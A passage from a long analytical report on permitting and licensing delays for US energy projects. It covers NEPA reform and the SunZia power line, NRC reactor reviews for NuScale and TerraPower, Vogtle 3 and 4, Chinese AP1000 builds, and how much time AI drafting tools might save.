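In 2023 Congress gave agencies two years to complete an environmental impact statement. Under the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an agency could extend the deadline in writing, after consulting the applicant, by as much time as it needed to finish. The White House withdrew those rules in 2025, but the deadline remains because it is in the statute. The deadline cannot explain much of the fall in the median review time up to 2024, since agencies had started many of those reviews before it existed.

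In May 2025, the Supreme Court made environmental impact statements easier to defend in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. An appeals court had overturned the approval of an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil, because the agency had not fully studied the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent, holding that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects and that judges should defer to agencies on how much detail to include. Agencies had often written long documents to guard against lawsuits, so the ruling could reduce the time spent on both writing and litigation.

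A month earlier, the Department of the Interior had announced emergency procedures for fossil fuels, minerals and some other energy projects, though not for wind or solar. They allow 14 days for an environmental assessment and 28 for a full environmental impact statement. The department used them to approve the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah in 11 days. This was an easy case because the mine already existed and its owner planned to disturb only about three more acres, but it shows how much an administration can shorten the usual timetable for a project it wants. Groom reported that the same administration had slowed permits for wind power.

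The largest change came on 3 December 2026, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate had passed 62 to 33 and the House 249 to 176. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), opponents now have 150 days to challenge an environmental review instead of six years. Only people who commented during the review can sue. A court that finds a flaw can send the review back to the agency but can no longer cancel the approval. Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

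Senator Heinrich was one of the bill's four sponsors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). The version they introduced also had a title on "project certainty", meaning limits on an agency's power to revoke its own approvals and reviews. A reversal of that kind delayed Resolution by more than four years. Democratic leaders in the House opposed the act, saying it guts NEPA and undermines tribal sovereignty, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026).

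The new limits on lawsuits would have done little for SunZia, because the line was finished before the courts had settled the tribes' case. The tribes sued eight months after the BLM's approval, so a 150-day limit might have barred their suit if it covered claims under historic preservation law and ran from the approval. But the Ninth Circuit counted from the start of construction, and by that count the tribes would probably have sued in time. A firm two-year limit on environmental impact statements would have helped more, because it would have cut about two years from the first review.

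### Customers, money and consent

Heinrich told Groom that a project like SunZia should be able to get the right answer in "five, six years, not 17". The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends environmental regulation, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay over the life of a project. SunZia's timeline partly supports both views. The two federal reviews took 89 of the 216 months between application and operation (about 41%). The 19 months of dispute with the military and the 71 months between the first approval and the second application took another 42%.

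Even with every permit, the owners could not have used those 71 months to build, because they did not yet have enough customers. A wind farm of this size and its power line depend on each other, and banks will not lend for either until someone has agreed to buy the power. When the BLM approved the first route in 2015, there was no firm plan for the wind farm. In July 2022 Pattern's chief executive told S&P Global that the company was only starting to sign up buyers. The $11 billion of financing closed in December 2023, seven months after the second approval (Fortune 2023). Permit delays caused part of this wait, since buyers do not commit to a line that may never open, but it is hard to say how much.

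An ordinary utility would have struggled to take on the project. A single utility cannot easily build a line across state borders, as an interviewee told WBUR (2024), and long lines often take at least ten years. Each state's regulator answers to customers in that state, and New Mexico's customers were being asked to live with a line that mainly serves Arizona and California.

Local consent probably helped SunZia more than any change in federal procedure would have. The owners spent years defending a route that conservationists disliked and the state would not approve. They won over most of these opponents after studying the cranes and moving the crossing. Stephanie Garcia Richard, New Mexico's public lands commissioner, drew a similar lesson in Axios (2025), advising developers to meet affected communities early and put more of the route on state land. Adjusting a route does not always win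 consent, however. The tribes objected to any line through the San Pedro Valley.

### What AI could take out of the review

Language models are well suited to environmental review because much of the work is reading old documents and writing new ones. PermitAI, a project the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory runs for the US Department of Energy, has gathered past reviews into a searchable collection. In 2024, researchers at the laboratory asked several language models questions about environmental impact statements. The models answered more accurately when a search tool first picked out the relevant passages than when they received the entire document. They did well on questions with a definite answer and worse on open-ended ones.

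In early 2026 the laboratory and OpenAI published a test in which AI agents drafted sections of statements from the source material. Specialists in environmental review judged the results and estimated that the agents could save one to five hours on each subsection, or up to 15% of drafting time. Drafting takes up much less than the full 26 months of the median review, so a 15% saving would shorten the review by well under four months. Current models are considerably better than those in either test, so the saving in drafting is probably larger now.

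A more useful calculation assumes that AI does all the analysis and writing instantly. Each review would still need about a month of scoping, a year of field surveys, three months of public comment and a month's wait before the decision, or 17 months in total. SunZia's two reviews would then have taken 34 months instead of 89, cutting about four and a half years, or a quarter of the time from application to operation. If the owners had done the surveys before applying, each review could have taken about five months.

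The quarter is close to an upper limit, because it rests on the assumption that the BLM was always waiting for documents. For some of that time it was waiting for the Department of Defense to decide, or was choosing between routes through Tucson's neighbourhoods and the San Pedro Valley. A model could have described the consequences of each route in an afternoon, but the agency would still have had to choose one and defend it.

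AI might have saved more time by finding a better route at the start. If the developers had proposed the final crossing in 2008, they might have avoided the dispute over missile tests, the state's dismissal and the second review. But nobody could have proposed the whole final route then, because 35 miles of it run beside Western Spirit, another Pattern power line, which opened only at the end of 2021.

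## Licensing a new reactor: NuScale and TerraPower

A new US reactor needs an environmental review, as SunZia did, and also a safety review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The BLM had to know where SunZia's pylons would stand, but the NRC checks a reactor's pipes, valves and accident calculations, so an unfinished design can more easily delay approval.

NuScale Power, an Oregon company, approached the NRC about a small reactor in 2008 and received certification for it in 2023. TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, applied in March 2024 to build a very different reactor in Wyoming and received a permit two years later. TerraPower was quicker partly because its permit covers only construction. The company must apply again before the plant can run.

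### Part 50, Part 52 and Part 53

The three licensing routes are named after parts of the federal regulations. Under Part 50, which dates from 1956, the owner applies for a construction permit with a preliminary design, then for an operating licence once the design is final. Construction can therefore start early, but the owner risks building a reactor that the NRC will not let it run.

Part 52, from 1989, moves licensing decisions earlier. A reactor designer can ask the NRC to certify a standard design, and a utility can then apply for one combined licence to build and operate it. The utility does not have to resubmit the safety information for a certified design (NRC, 2012). But the design must be final before construction begins, and later changes need licence amendments, according to *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin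 and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Idaho National Laboratory.

A certification is a federal regulation, so after the technical review the NRC has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and publish a final rule. Designers who want to avoid this can ask for a standard design approval, which is a finding by the NRC's staff that the design meets the requirements. Utilities can cite the approval when they apply for a licence, but it does not guarantee them one (Nuclear News, *NRC approves NuScale uprated SMR design*, 2025).

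The NRC (2026) issued Part 53 on 25 March 2026. It sets safety standards for any type of reactor and relies more on risk calculations than the older rules do. Those rules mostly assume a light-water reactor, which is cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other types have had to request exemptions. Part 53 took effect on 29 April and is optional, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

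Even a light-water design can fit the old rules badly. NuScale wanted six operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room, but the staffing table in Part 50 covers at most two reactors per control room. The NRC had to write separate staffing rules into NuScale's certification.

### NuScale's first design, 2008–2023

NuScale's reactor grew out of work at Oregon State University in the early 2000s. The NRC had never certified a reactor like it. Up to 12 modules, each producing 50 megawatts of electricity, sit in a shared pool of water. After an accident, natural circulation cools the core, so the plant doesn't need emergency diesel generators or pumps to inject water.

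| Period | Length | What NuScale was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2008 to December 2016 | 8 years 8 months | Its own design work, tests and application |
| December 2016 to March 2017 | 3 months | The NRC's check that the application was complete |
| March 2017 to August 2020 | 3 years 5 months | The safety review |
| August 2020 to July 2021 | 10 months | The proposed rule |
| July to October 2021 | 3½ months | Public comment |
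| October 2021 to February 2023 | 16 months | The final rule |

The starting date comes from IEER (2023), a report by a research institute critical of the project. According to NuScale, more than 800 people worked on the application over eight years. In 2020 the company said that preparing it had cost over $500 million and taken more than 2 million hours of labour. That is about 1,000 years of full-time work for one person, or an average of about 115 full-time workers throughout the period before filing. The application ran to about 12,000 pages. NuScale also submitted 14 reports on particular topics and gave the NRC's auditors access to more than 2 million pages of supporting documents.

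The application still had important gaps. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) records that NuScale had not finished designing the piping and did the missing calculations while the staff reviewed the rest. NuScale also had not finished testing a new device that keeps the reactor's emergency cooling valves, which open in an accident, from opening at the wrong time. Tests of the device during the review showed that many design changes were required.

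These changes took a lot of work but added little to the official schedule. The NRC had allowed 42 months for the review and finished in 41. According to the NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*, a late design change pushed one milestone back from 23 June to 31 July 2020, but the staff still issued the final safety report on 28 August, 11 days early. But the 42-month schedule probably had room for some redesign, so a complete application might have taken less time.

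The NRC staff's approval let customers start planning, but making it a regulation took another 30 months, until the *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) took effect on 21 February 2023. By then NuScale had already applied for approval of a larger version, so a faster rulemaking would probably not have brought a plant any closer to being built. In 2025 the company was still trying to sign its first US customer, according to Utility Dive.

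### The applicant's time and the regulator's

Between April 2008 and February 2023, NuScale spent 58% of the time working alone, apart from meetings with the NRC before it applied. NuScale and the NRC both worked on the application for 25% of the time, and NuScale spent the remaining 17% waiting for the rule certifying its design.

The applicant's share is much larger when measured in hours. The NRC has spent between 108,000 and 257,000 staff hours on each of six design certifications, averaging about 179,000, according to its *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2023). NuScale's 2 million hours were 11 times that average. Costs divide similarly. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) estimated that NuScale would pay the NRC $67 million to $77 million in all, or about 15% of what the company spent on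 preparing the application. *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews*, by the NRC's Bradford (2015), cited one small-reactor developer that had spent about $300 million by then, only $4 million of it on NRC fees.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, argues in a report that reviews have become too expensive and too detailed. NuScale's head of regulatory affairs was a main contributor. The figures support part of the argument.

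| Design | Filed | Certified | Years | NRC fees (2017 dollars) | NRC questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | 1987 | 1997 | 9.6 | $32 million | 2,317 |
| System 80+ | 1989 | 1997 | 8.2 | $24 million | 532 |
| AP600 | 1992 | 1999 | 7.5 | $41 million | 5,005 |
| AP1000, with amendment | 2002 | 2011 | 8.4 | $55 million | 7,022 |
| ESBWR | 2005 | 2014 | 9.1 | $78 million | 7,345 |

Fees and the number of questions rose steeply, but the length of the process barely changed. NuScale's certification took 6.1 years, less than any in the table, even though its design was one of the most unusual. Staff hours are evidently a poor guide to how long a certification takes.

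The institute also argues that a safer and simpler reactor should need less review. NuScale has a third as many safety systems as a large plant. But the rules require an applicant to show that each safety feature works, and engineers had little operating experience with NuScale's new ones. NuScale later asked the NRC to accept less design detail and test data at certification and to rely more on inspections during construction. NRC staff agreed to consider this in some areas but said they still had to reach a safety finding at the design stage.

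The NRC's questions took up time on both sides. The NRC proposed that NuScale answer each one within 30 days, and the company asked for 60. It met the 60-day deadline about 70% of the time, and many of the late answers concerned the 29 issues that the two sides had marked as most difficult. The Nuclear Energy Institute complained that applicants often waited months to hear whether an answer was good enough.

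### Designs that build on earlier ones

The first review of the AP1000, a 1,100-megawatt reactor from Westinghouse, was much faster. Westinghouse filed its application on 28 March 2002 and the NRC accepted it on 25 June, according to the NRC's *AP1000 Design Certification* (2006). The staff approved the design on 13 September 2004, and the NRC published the final rule on 27 January 2006. The certification took three years and ten months.

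Spangler and colleagues also date it from 2002 to 2006, but elsewhere in the same study they say it took two years. The shorter figure roughly fits the technical review, which took just under 27 months from acceptance to design approval, but it leaves out the rulemaking.

After the certification, Westinghouse applied in May 2007 to amend the design, and the NRC approved the amended version at the end of 2011. The amendment took four years and seven months, longer than the original certification. The 8.4 years in the table is the total for the two reviews, excluding the 16 months between them.

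The first review was quick because the AP1000 is an enlarged AP600, which the NRC had certified in 1999. The staff still required tests of the new passive safety systems, which cool the reactor without pumps, but they did not require Westinghouse to build and test a prototype of one large valve that lowers the reactor's pressure in an accident. A member of the public objected that the agency had made this decision under schedule pressure, which the NRC denied. When its staff assumed that such valves would fail ten times as often, the estimated risk of core damage only tripled, to about six in 10 million per year.

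NuScale's larger version has six modules per plant, each producing 77 megawatts instead of 50. The NRC (2025) accepted the application in July 2023 and approved the design on 29 May 2025, less than two years later. But NuScale had submitted the last part of the application at the start of January 2023, according to the NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review*. Approval took 29 months from that date, compared with 44 months for the first design. This time NuScale asked only for a standard design approval, so there was no rulemaking afterwards.

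The NRC finished reviewing the larger version about two months ahead of schedule. IEER had expected the review to run late, citing the 99 significant observations the NRC sent NuScale on its draft documents in November 2022. That early criticism may have helped by exposing gaps before the official review period began.

### TerraPower in Wyoming

TerraPower's plant near Kemmerer, Wyoming, will use liquid sodium as its coolant. The reactor will produce 345 megawatts, and heat stored in tanks of molten salt can raise the output to 500 megawatts for a few hours. The company chose to license the plant under Part 50, so it did not need a certified design before construction.

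| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | TerraPower applies for a construction permit |
| May 2024 | The NRC accepts the application |
| October 2025 | Final environmental impact statement |
| December 2025 | Safety evaluation |
| 4 March 2026 | The commissioners authorise the permit |
| 9 March 2026 | The staff issue it |

The NRC (2026) announced that its staff had finished the technical review in less than 18 months, though the dates it gave, May 2024 and December 2025, are at least 18 months apart. The hearing that follows every such review took about three months. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the initial check of the application and the hearing had together added 18 months in some earlier cases. According to TerraPower, quoted in *Wyoming nuclear power plant receives federal approval for reactor construction* (Bleizeffer, 2026), the company had worked with the NRC's staff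 for more than four years, so the full process began well before the application.

Crews broke ground on the non-nuclear parts of the site in June 2024, three months after TerraPower applied for its permit and 21 months before it received one. The design makes this easier than at a conventional plant, because the salt tanks and turbines stand apart from the reactor. TerraPower could therefore build during part of the wait, at the risk of losing its money if the NRC refused the permit. Construction officially started in April 2026, about six weeks after the permit was issued, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). The short gap suggests that the nuclear work had been waiting for the permit.

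TerraPower still needs an operating licence. In 2022 the NRC's standard schedule for reviewing an application for one was 36 months for reactors not cooled by water. The review can overlap with construction, so it need not delay the opening if TerraPower finishes the design and applies early enough. A late design would cost more at this stage than at the permit stage, because the company would be paying for a completed plant it could not run.

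### The 18-month limit

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and lowered the hourly fees for developers of advanced designs. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, gave the agency at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and ordered a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC has also proposed letting applicants reuse designs that the Departments of Energy and War have already authorised and tested.

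The results so far look good, but they are weak evidence that the order works. The NRC approved the larger version of NuScale's reactor six days after Trump signed the order, so nearly all of the review predated it. Camacho (2025), in *NuScale secures NRC approval for second small reactor design*, reported that the agency was under White House pressure to move faster. TerraPower's permit came about 22 months after the NRC accepted the application, and the order was in effect for fewer than ten of those months.

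As with environmental reviews, a time limit may only move work to before the official review begins, because it gives the NRC good reason to reject incomplete applications and ask for more beforehand. The Nuclear Energy Institute has warned against using the pre-application period this way.

Critics worry more about what a short review would miss. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that TerraPower's sodium coolant can catch fire and that the plant will lack a conventional containment building. In NuScale's first review, one problem came to light late. Water boils inside the tubes of the reactor's steam generators, and under some conditions the flow can surge back and forth. NuScale stated in an early version of its application that a device at the mouth of each tube "precludes" such oscillations. In a later version it promised only to reduce them to acceptable limits, and in a third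 to reduce the potential for them. The staff noticed the inconsistency after finishing an advanced draft of their safety report in December 2019. NuScale had tested the devices only with water flowing forwards.

An 18-month limit would have ended that review in September 2018, more than a year before the staff raised the issue. But even after the longer review, the NRC certified the design with this question still open, along with two others about radiation shielding and a possible leak, and required any company that builds the plant to answer them.

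### AI for licence documents

Companies have started to use AI on this paperwork. NuScale has adopted Gordian, an AI platform that the start-up Everstar built for the nuclear industry. Nucleation Capital (2026), an investment firm with a financial interest in nuclear companies, argues that AI agents can now do the laborious risk analysis that Part 53 rewards, and cites a September 2026 paper by Rieck and Kadambi on how to do it. Most of the evidence for such tools consists of claims like these. The closest to a measurement is the estimated saving of up to 15% in drafting environmental statements.

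According to the NRC's log, the staff asked NuScale a question about regional climate on 16 October 2017, and NuScale replied on 15 December, the sixtieth day. An AI system could probably have drafted the answer in minutes, but the climate questions were not holding up the review. The staff were still waiting for answers about how the reactor would behave in an accident, and some of those depended on tests and redesign. Faster replies to the easy questions would mostly have added slack to the schedule rather than shortened the review.

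Faster design could have saved more time before NuScale applied. If unfinished design work held the company up for half of the 104 months before it applied, doing that work ten times faster would have saved about 47 months, roughly a quarter of the time to certification. The true share is uncertain, because the company also had to build test equipment and raise hundreds of millions of dollars. The saving would come only once per design, since later plants can use the same certificate.

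AI could also improve the application itself. The steam generator problem was partly a contradiction between versions of a 12,000-page document. Software that compared each version with the last could have flagged the contradiction immediately, though NuScale would still have needed to run a test with the water flowing backwards.

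## A nuclear plant begun before its design was finished: Vogtle 3 and 4

Georgia Power and three other utilities own Vogtle 3 and 4, two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors now running at the Vogtle power station near Waynesboro, Georgia. The two reactors were the first in the US in 35 years to begin construction and reach operation, according to *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff*, a Department of Energy report (Kozeracki, Vlahoplus and colleagues, 2024).

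The owners used the Part 52 process, so the design was supposed to be final before construction. Certification had settled the NRC's safety questions, but factories and construction crews need much more detail, including the exact dimensions of each part and the assembly order. Some of that detailed engineering was still missing when construction began in 2013.

### 42 months planned, 124 taken

Spangler and colleagues reproduce a schedule published in 2006, about a year before anyone ordered an AP1000, that allowed 60 months from order to commercial operation. The first 18 months were for excavation and manufacturing modules, the large prefabricated sections that crews assemble into much of the plant. The other 42 months ran from first concrete to operation.

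Crews poured the first concrete for unit 3 in March 2013, and the unit began commercial operation in July 2023, 124 months later. Unit 4 took 125 months, from November 2013 to April 2024. The owners had expected both units by 2016 or 2017. The cost rose from about $14 billion to about $32 billion.

Westinghouse's bankruptcy and Covid-19 explain part of the delay. Westinghouse had taken on both design and construction at a fixed price, and went bankrupt in 2017. Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent, then took over the management and hired the construction company Bechtel. Spangler and colleagues estimate that the bankruptcy caused ten months of delay and Covid-19 three to six. Without either, unit 3 would still have taken about nine years. The unfinished design also contributed to the bankruptcy, because the fixed price left Westinghouse paying for much of the rework.

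Congress had offered tax credits to owners who applied for a reactor licence by the end of 2008, began construction by 2014 and started the reactor by 2021, according to *Unlocking Reductions in the Construction Costs of Nuclear* (2020), a study by the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency. The agency thinks these deadlines partly explain why Vogtle and a similar project in South Carolina started with incomplete designs. Designing a new reactor takes several million hours of engineering. If software had done much of that work before 2013, the owners might have met the construction deadline with finished drawings.

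### One design change, from the drawing to the crew

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how a small error spreads. A factory making a component finds that the tolerances on the reactor vendor's drawing are wrong. Under the rules that applied at Vogtle, the correction could go through four steps.

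1. The factory stops work and returns the drawing. The vendor's engineers correct it and repeat any calculation that used the old dimensions, such as the stress on the part in an earthquake.
2. The engineers check whether the change affects the licence, which sorts the design into tiers. The owner can change most of Tier 2 without asking the NRC. A specially marked part of Tier 2 needs a licence amendment, and a change to Tier 1 needs an exemption as well.
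3. The factory remakes the part. If crews have already installed it, they have to take it out, and engineers may have to redraw the pipes or walls around it.
4. The crew that should have installed the part waits or moves to less urgent work. The owner pays for the crew's hours, the idle factory, the extra engineering and the interest on its loans.

The second step can take longest. The average review of a Vogtle amendment grew from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024). In 2017 NRC managers set a target of finishing 90% of reviews within 180 days. Staff did not always meet the target, but reviews became faster, and two simple requests later took 46 and 63 days.

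The change delays the opening only if the part has no spare time left in the schedule. A small valve may have months to spare. The largest modules have very little spare time, because cranes lower them through the open top of the building in a strict order, and one late module can hold up everything that goes in above it.

Modules were a persistent problem at Vogtle. Kozeracki and colleagues report that fabricators received incomplete designs, which changed after work had started, and that some modules were unrealistic to build as drawn. Others could not leave the factory because quality paperwork was missing. The site's managers eventually gave up on the fabricator finishing the modules and had them shipped to Georgia for crews to complete. Faults kept appearing after installation, and between 40% and 80% of components failed when engineers tested them, depending on the period.

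Shortages of skilled workers made this worse. In 2020 and 2021 crews spent 1.3 to 1.4 hours on work planned to take one hour, and half of the electricians left between unit 3 and unit 4. Some of the low productivity came from the design, which packed so much equipment into a small building that crews got in each other's way, but records of hours worked cannot show how much.

### How many amendments Vogtle needed

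Published counts of the licence amendments range from "over 180" to about 200. They differ mainly in what they cover.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Over 180 | Spangler and colleagues' round figure for the whole project |
| 187 | Requests whose submission dates, from 2012 to 2022, Spangler and colleagues collected |
| 195 | Requests the NRC had completed by 9 August 2023 |
| About 200 | Kozeracki and colleagues' round figure |
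| 222 | All the NRC's licensing actions for the two units, including nine separate exemptions and 18 alternatives to engineering codes |

The best count of the requests is 195. The NRC's count was still 195 in February 2024, when its staff presented the slides of the *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report* (2024). The count of 187 is missing eight requests, probably because they were filed late or are hard to find in public records.

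None of these figures counts design changes. Some requests had almost nothing to do with the design, such as those correcting a document's bibliography, which were needed because the licence protected the entire document. Others saved work by combining or deleting tests that the owner had to pass before start-up, and the list of tests for unit 3 shrank from 875 to 398. Engineers at Vogtle and the South Carolina project also issued thousands of field changes and late redesigns after the projects were licensed, and most of these evidently needed no amendment.

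The NRC concluded that its work had caused no unnecessary delay at Vogtle. It approved most amendments by the date the owner had requested, and 63% of the reviews took less than 180 days. Once the owner had reported that all required tests were complete, the agency took about a week to authorise operation. This is the agency's assessment of itself, and "unnecessary" may exclude delays it considers justified. But the evidence on dates is fairly strong, and if the approvals arrived when the owner wanted them, the time went mostly into the changes themselves.

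### Bechtel's review at V.C. Summer

V.C. Summer units 2 and 3 in South Carolina used the same reactor and main contractors as Vogtle, and crews poured the first concrete at both projects in the same month. Bechtel reviewed the South Carolina project for its owners well before taking over construction at Vogtle. In Spangler and colleagues' summary, Bechtel found that "the issued design is often not constructible". It recommended more checks by people with construction experience, so that engineers would find gaps in the drawings well before crews needed the drawings.

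Bechtel also found problems that better drawings would not have solved. The schedule lacked detail and did not match the real state of the work. Nobody had clear authority to make decisions, and morale was low. The contract suited neither the owners nor the contractors. At Vogtle, the two sides were already disputing $800 million in costs from late regulatory approvals and $58 million for excavation before anyone had poured nuclear concrete.

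The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned construction in August 2017, after spending more than $9 billion. They faced a total cost of up to $24 billion and completion no earlier than 2023. Workers had already installed Unit 2's reactor vessel.

### How complete other designs were at first concrete

The Nuclear Energy Agency divides reactor design into conceptual, preliminary, basic and detailed stages. The basic stage is enough for a safety case. The percentages below refer to the detailed stage, which includes specifications for suppliers.

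| Plant | Design | Construction began | Detailed design at the start | Time to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | EPR | 2005 | Only partly complete | About 18 years |
| Flamanville 3, France | EPR | 2007 | About 40% | 17 years, to first power |
| Vogtle 3, United States | AP1000 | 2013 | Incomplete, particularly the specifications for key components | 10 years 4 months |
| Barakah 1, United Arab Emirates | APR1400 | 2012 | 70–80%, if it followed usual Korean practice | Almost 9 years |
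| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and 7, Japan | ABWR | 1990s | 70–80%, if they followed usual Japanese practice | Under 52 months |

These percentages are rough. The Flamanville figure is an estimate from a 2019 review for EDF, the plant's owner, and the Korean and Japanese figures describe general industry practice. The result depends on whether engineers count drawings, hours or approved calculations. An average also hides important gaps. At Flamanville, engineers had only just begun the detailed studies of safety, fire, external hazards and the qualification of materials, all of which can change the shape of a building. Kozeracki and colleagues recommend at least 90% before construction under Part 52, but they define this as everything that engineers can finish before choosing a site, so their 90% would be a smaller share of the full set of drawings.

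The EPR is a large French-German reactor. Its suppliers, Areva and Siemens, agreed to build the first one at Olkiluoto in Finland for a fixed €3 billion, partly because they hoped to lead a revival of nuclear construction. Finnish and French regulators had different requirements, so engineers finished two versions of the design in parallel and could learn little from each other. Flamanville, the French plant, went through more than 4,500 design modifications. For much of the project, several teams shared the management, many of them off site, and they treated each change separately. The NEA attributes about 30% of Flamanville's cost overrun, or €1,770 of almost €5,900 per kilowatt, to the immature design, and slightly more to project management.

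China began two EPRs at Taishan in 2009, with EDF as a partner, and the first entered commercial operation in December 2018. Construction took about half as long as for the European units and cost €2,900 per kilowatt, compared with €7,575 at Flamanville. Taishan's builders could use the lessons from Flamanville, and they had a clearer management structure and a supply industry that was already busy with other reactors.

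A finished design does not guarantee a quick opening. Builders had largely completed Barakah 1 by 2018, but the operating company needed until 2020 to prepare its staff and obtain a licence. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is better evidence for finishing the design first, because the two Japanese units were also first-of-a-kind. Their builders completed detailed engineering and planning studies before starting construction, ordered parts early and allowed only design changes they had tested.

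Across a group of recent projects that the agency does not name, the share of the design finished at the start of construction accounts statistically for about 80% of the variation in cost. This probably overstates the effect of design completion, because countries that start with finished designs, such as South Korea, also build reactors regularly, and some of them pay much lower wages.

### Why American reactors became more expensive

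US nuclear costs were rising long before Vogtle, and the older projects are better documented. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 US plants and found that the cost of a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. For three of the four standard designs that companies had built most often, the first plant was the cheapest, although engineers usually expect repeat plants to cost less.

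They then took one Westinghouse design and divided its cost into 61 accounts, such as the turbine generator or site supervision. For each account they calculated its share of the total increase between 1976 and 1987:

share of account *i* = (rise in the cost of account *i*) ÷ (rise in the total cost)

Indirect costs made up 72% of the increase. These include engineering, purchasing, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. The other 28% came from the materials, equipment and labour that went directly into the plant.

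Design is only one of these indirect costs and contributed much less than 72%. Delay may also explain some of the increase, since an owner pays supervisors and rents site offices for as long as construction lasts. The compilers of the cost database blamed rapidly growing safety rules, constant redesign and drawings finished too close to the start of the work. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that the literature offers many such explanations but little quantitative evidence. They also found that labour productivity at recent plants was up to 13 times lower than the industry expected.

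Forsyth and colleagues tried to estimate how much each cause contributed to delays as well as costs. They compared two cost models of a US reactor entering service in 1987 and sought to explain the 26-month difference between a well-run project, which took 72 months, and a typical one, which took 98.

| Who caused the overrun | Share of the 26-month delay | Share of the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
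| Equipment suppliers | 40% | 11% |
| Design and management team | 28% | 41% |
| Construction subcontractors | 19% | 26% |
| Regulator | 13% | 22% |

The difference between the two columns matters for any estimate that uses costs to measure time, because late equipment can delay an almost complete plant for months while adding little to its cost.

The shares depend heavily on assumptions. The researchers calculated that rework and low productivity would cause 16.6 months of delay, and assigned the remaining 9.4 months to late deliveries. They chose the skill ratings of the designers and builders. When they lowered the builders' rating from medium-high to medium, the subcontractors' share of the extra cost rose from 26% to 38%. They also blamed the regulator for all the rework that came from incomplete designs, because the NRC often ordered changes during construction in the 1970s and 1980s.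 At Vogtle, most of that blame would fall on Westinghouse.

In the model's inputs, rework causes 32% of the delay. Incomplete designs cause 36% of that rework, and mistakes by the architects and engineers cause another 43%. As a rough estimate, incomplete designs account for about three of the 26 months of delay and the mistakes for about three and a half. Together they make up a quarter of the delay, before counting the time crews lose while they wait for instructions.

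### Two series of AP1000s in China

In 2009 and 2010, crews at Sanmen and Haiyang in China began building four reactors of the same design as Vogtle 3 and 4. Each was planned to take four and a half to five years but took between 8.6 and 9.4. Since 2022 Chinese companies have begun nine units of a local version, the CAP1000, and expect each to take about 56 months (4.7 years).

Spangler and colleagues compared the average number of days from first concrete to each milestone.

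| Milestone | First series | Second series | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary building module in place | 143 | 74 | 69 |
| Steam generator module in place | 314 | 197 | 117 |
| Water tank module in place | 684 | 346 | 338 |
| Reactor vessel installed | 1,249 | 547 | 702 |
| Top of the containment vessel in place | 1,641 | 797 | 844 |

By the last milestone, the second series had saved more than two years. The largest gain came in the interval between installing the water tank module and installing the reactor vessel. That interval averaged 564 days in the first series and 214 in the second.

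The comparison covers only about the first half of the original four units' schedule. Those units took more than four years to finish after the top of the containment vessel was in place, and by mid-2025 no CAP1000 had reached the tests that follow that step. The averages for the later milestones include only the units that had reached them, so they are biased toward faster units.

The first CAP1400, a larger Chinese reactor based on the AP1000, connected to the grid after 1,961 days, 39% sooner than the average for the first series.

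The second series had three advantages over the first. Its design was finished and included improvements that made the modules easier to fit together. Chinese suppliers made more than 80% of the content, so the builders depended less on imported parts. The crews and managers had already worked through the problems of the first four units. Every CAP1000 has all three advantages and none of the original units had any, so comparing the two groups cannot show how much each one contributed. Safety rules also differed, because regulators ordered changes to the first series after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

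A comparison with China narrows the possible causes of Vogtle's delays a little. China had been building reactors without a break, but its first AP1000s still took nearly as long as Vogtle, so general construction experience was not enough to prevent delays. The first Chinese units and Vogtle both had an immature design and an untried supply chain. Sometimes these were the same problem, as when the coolant pumps in China needed extensive redesign and new tests.

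The CAP1400 suggests that suppliers and crews affect how long construction takes, because Chinese companies built it in about five and a third years even though its design was new. But the Fukushima accident had delayed the project, which probably gave its engineers more time to finish the drawings before the first concrete was poured.

Vogtle 4 is another partial test, since engineers had corrected most of the design on unit 3. Kozeracki and colleagues report that unit 3 took 783 days to get from its cold pressure test to the first heating of the reactor after fuel loading, while unit 4 took 288. The longest stage, between the end of the hot tests and the NRC's authorisation to operate, fell from 371 days to 88. NRC inspectors spent about 34,400 hours directly inspecting unit 3 and 19,100 on unit 4. But many of the people testing unit 4 had just tested unit 3, so this comparison also mixes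 the effect of a settled design with that of practice.

### Forecasts for the next American units

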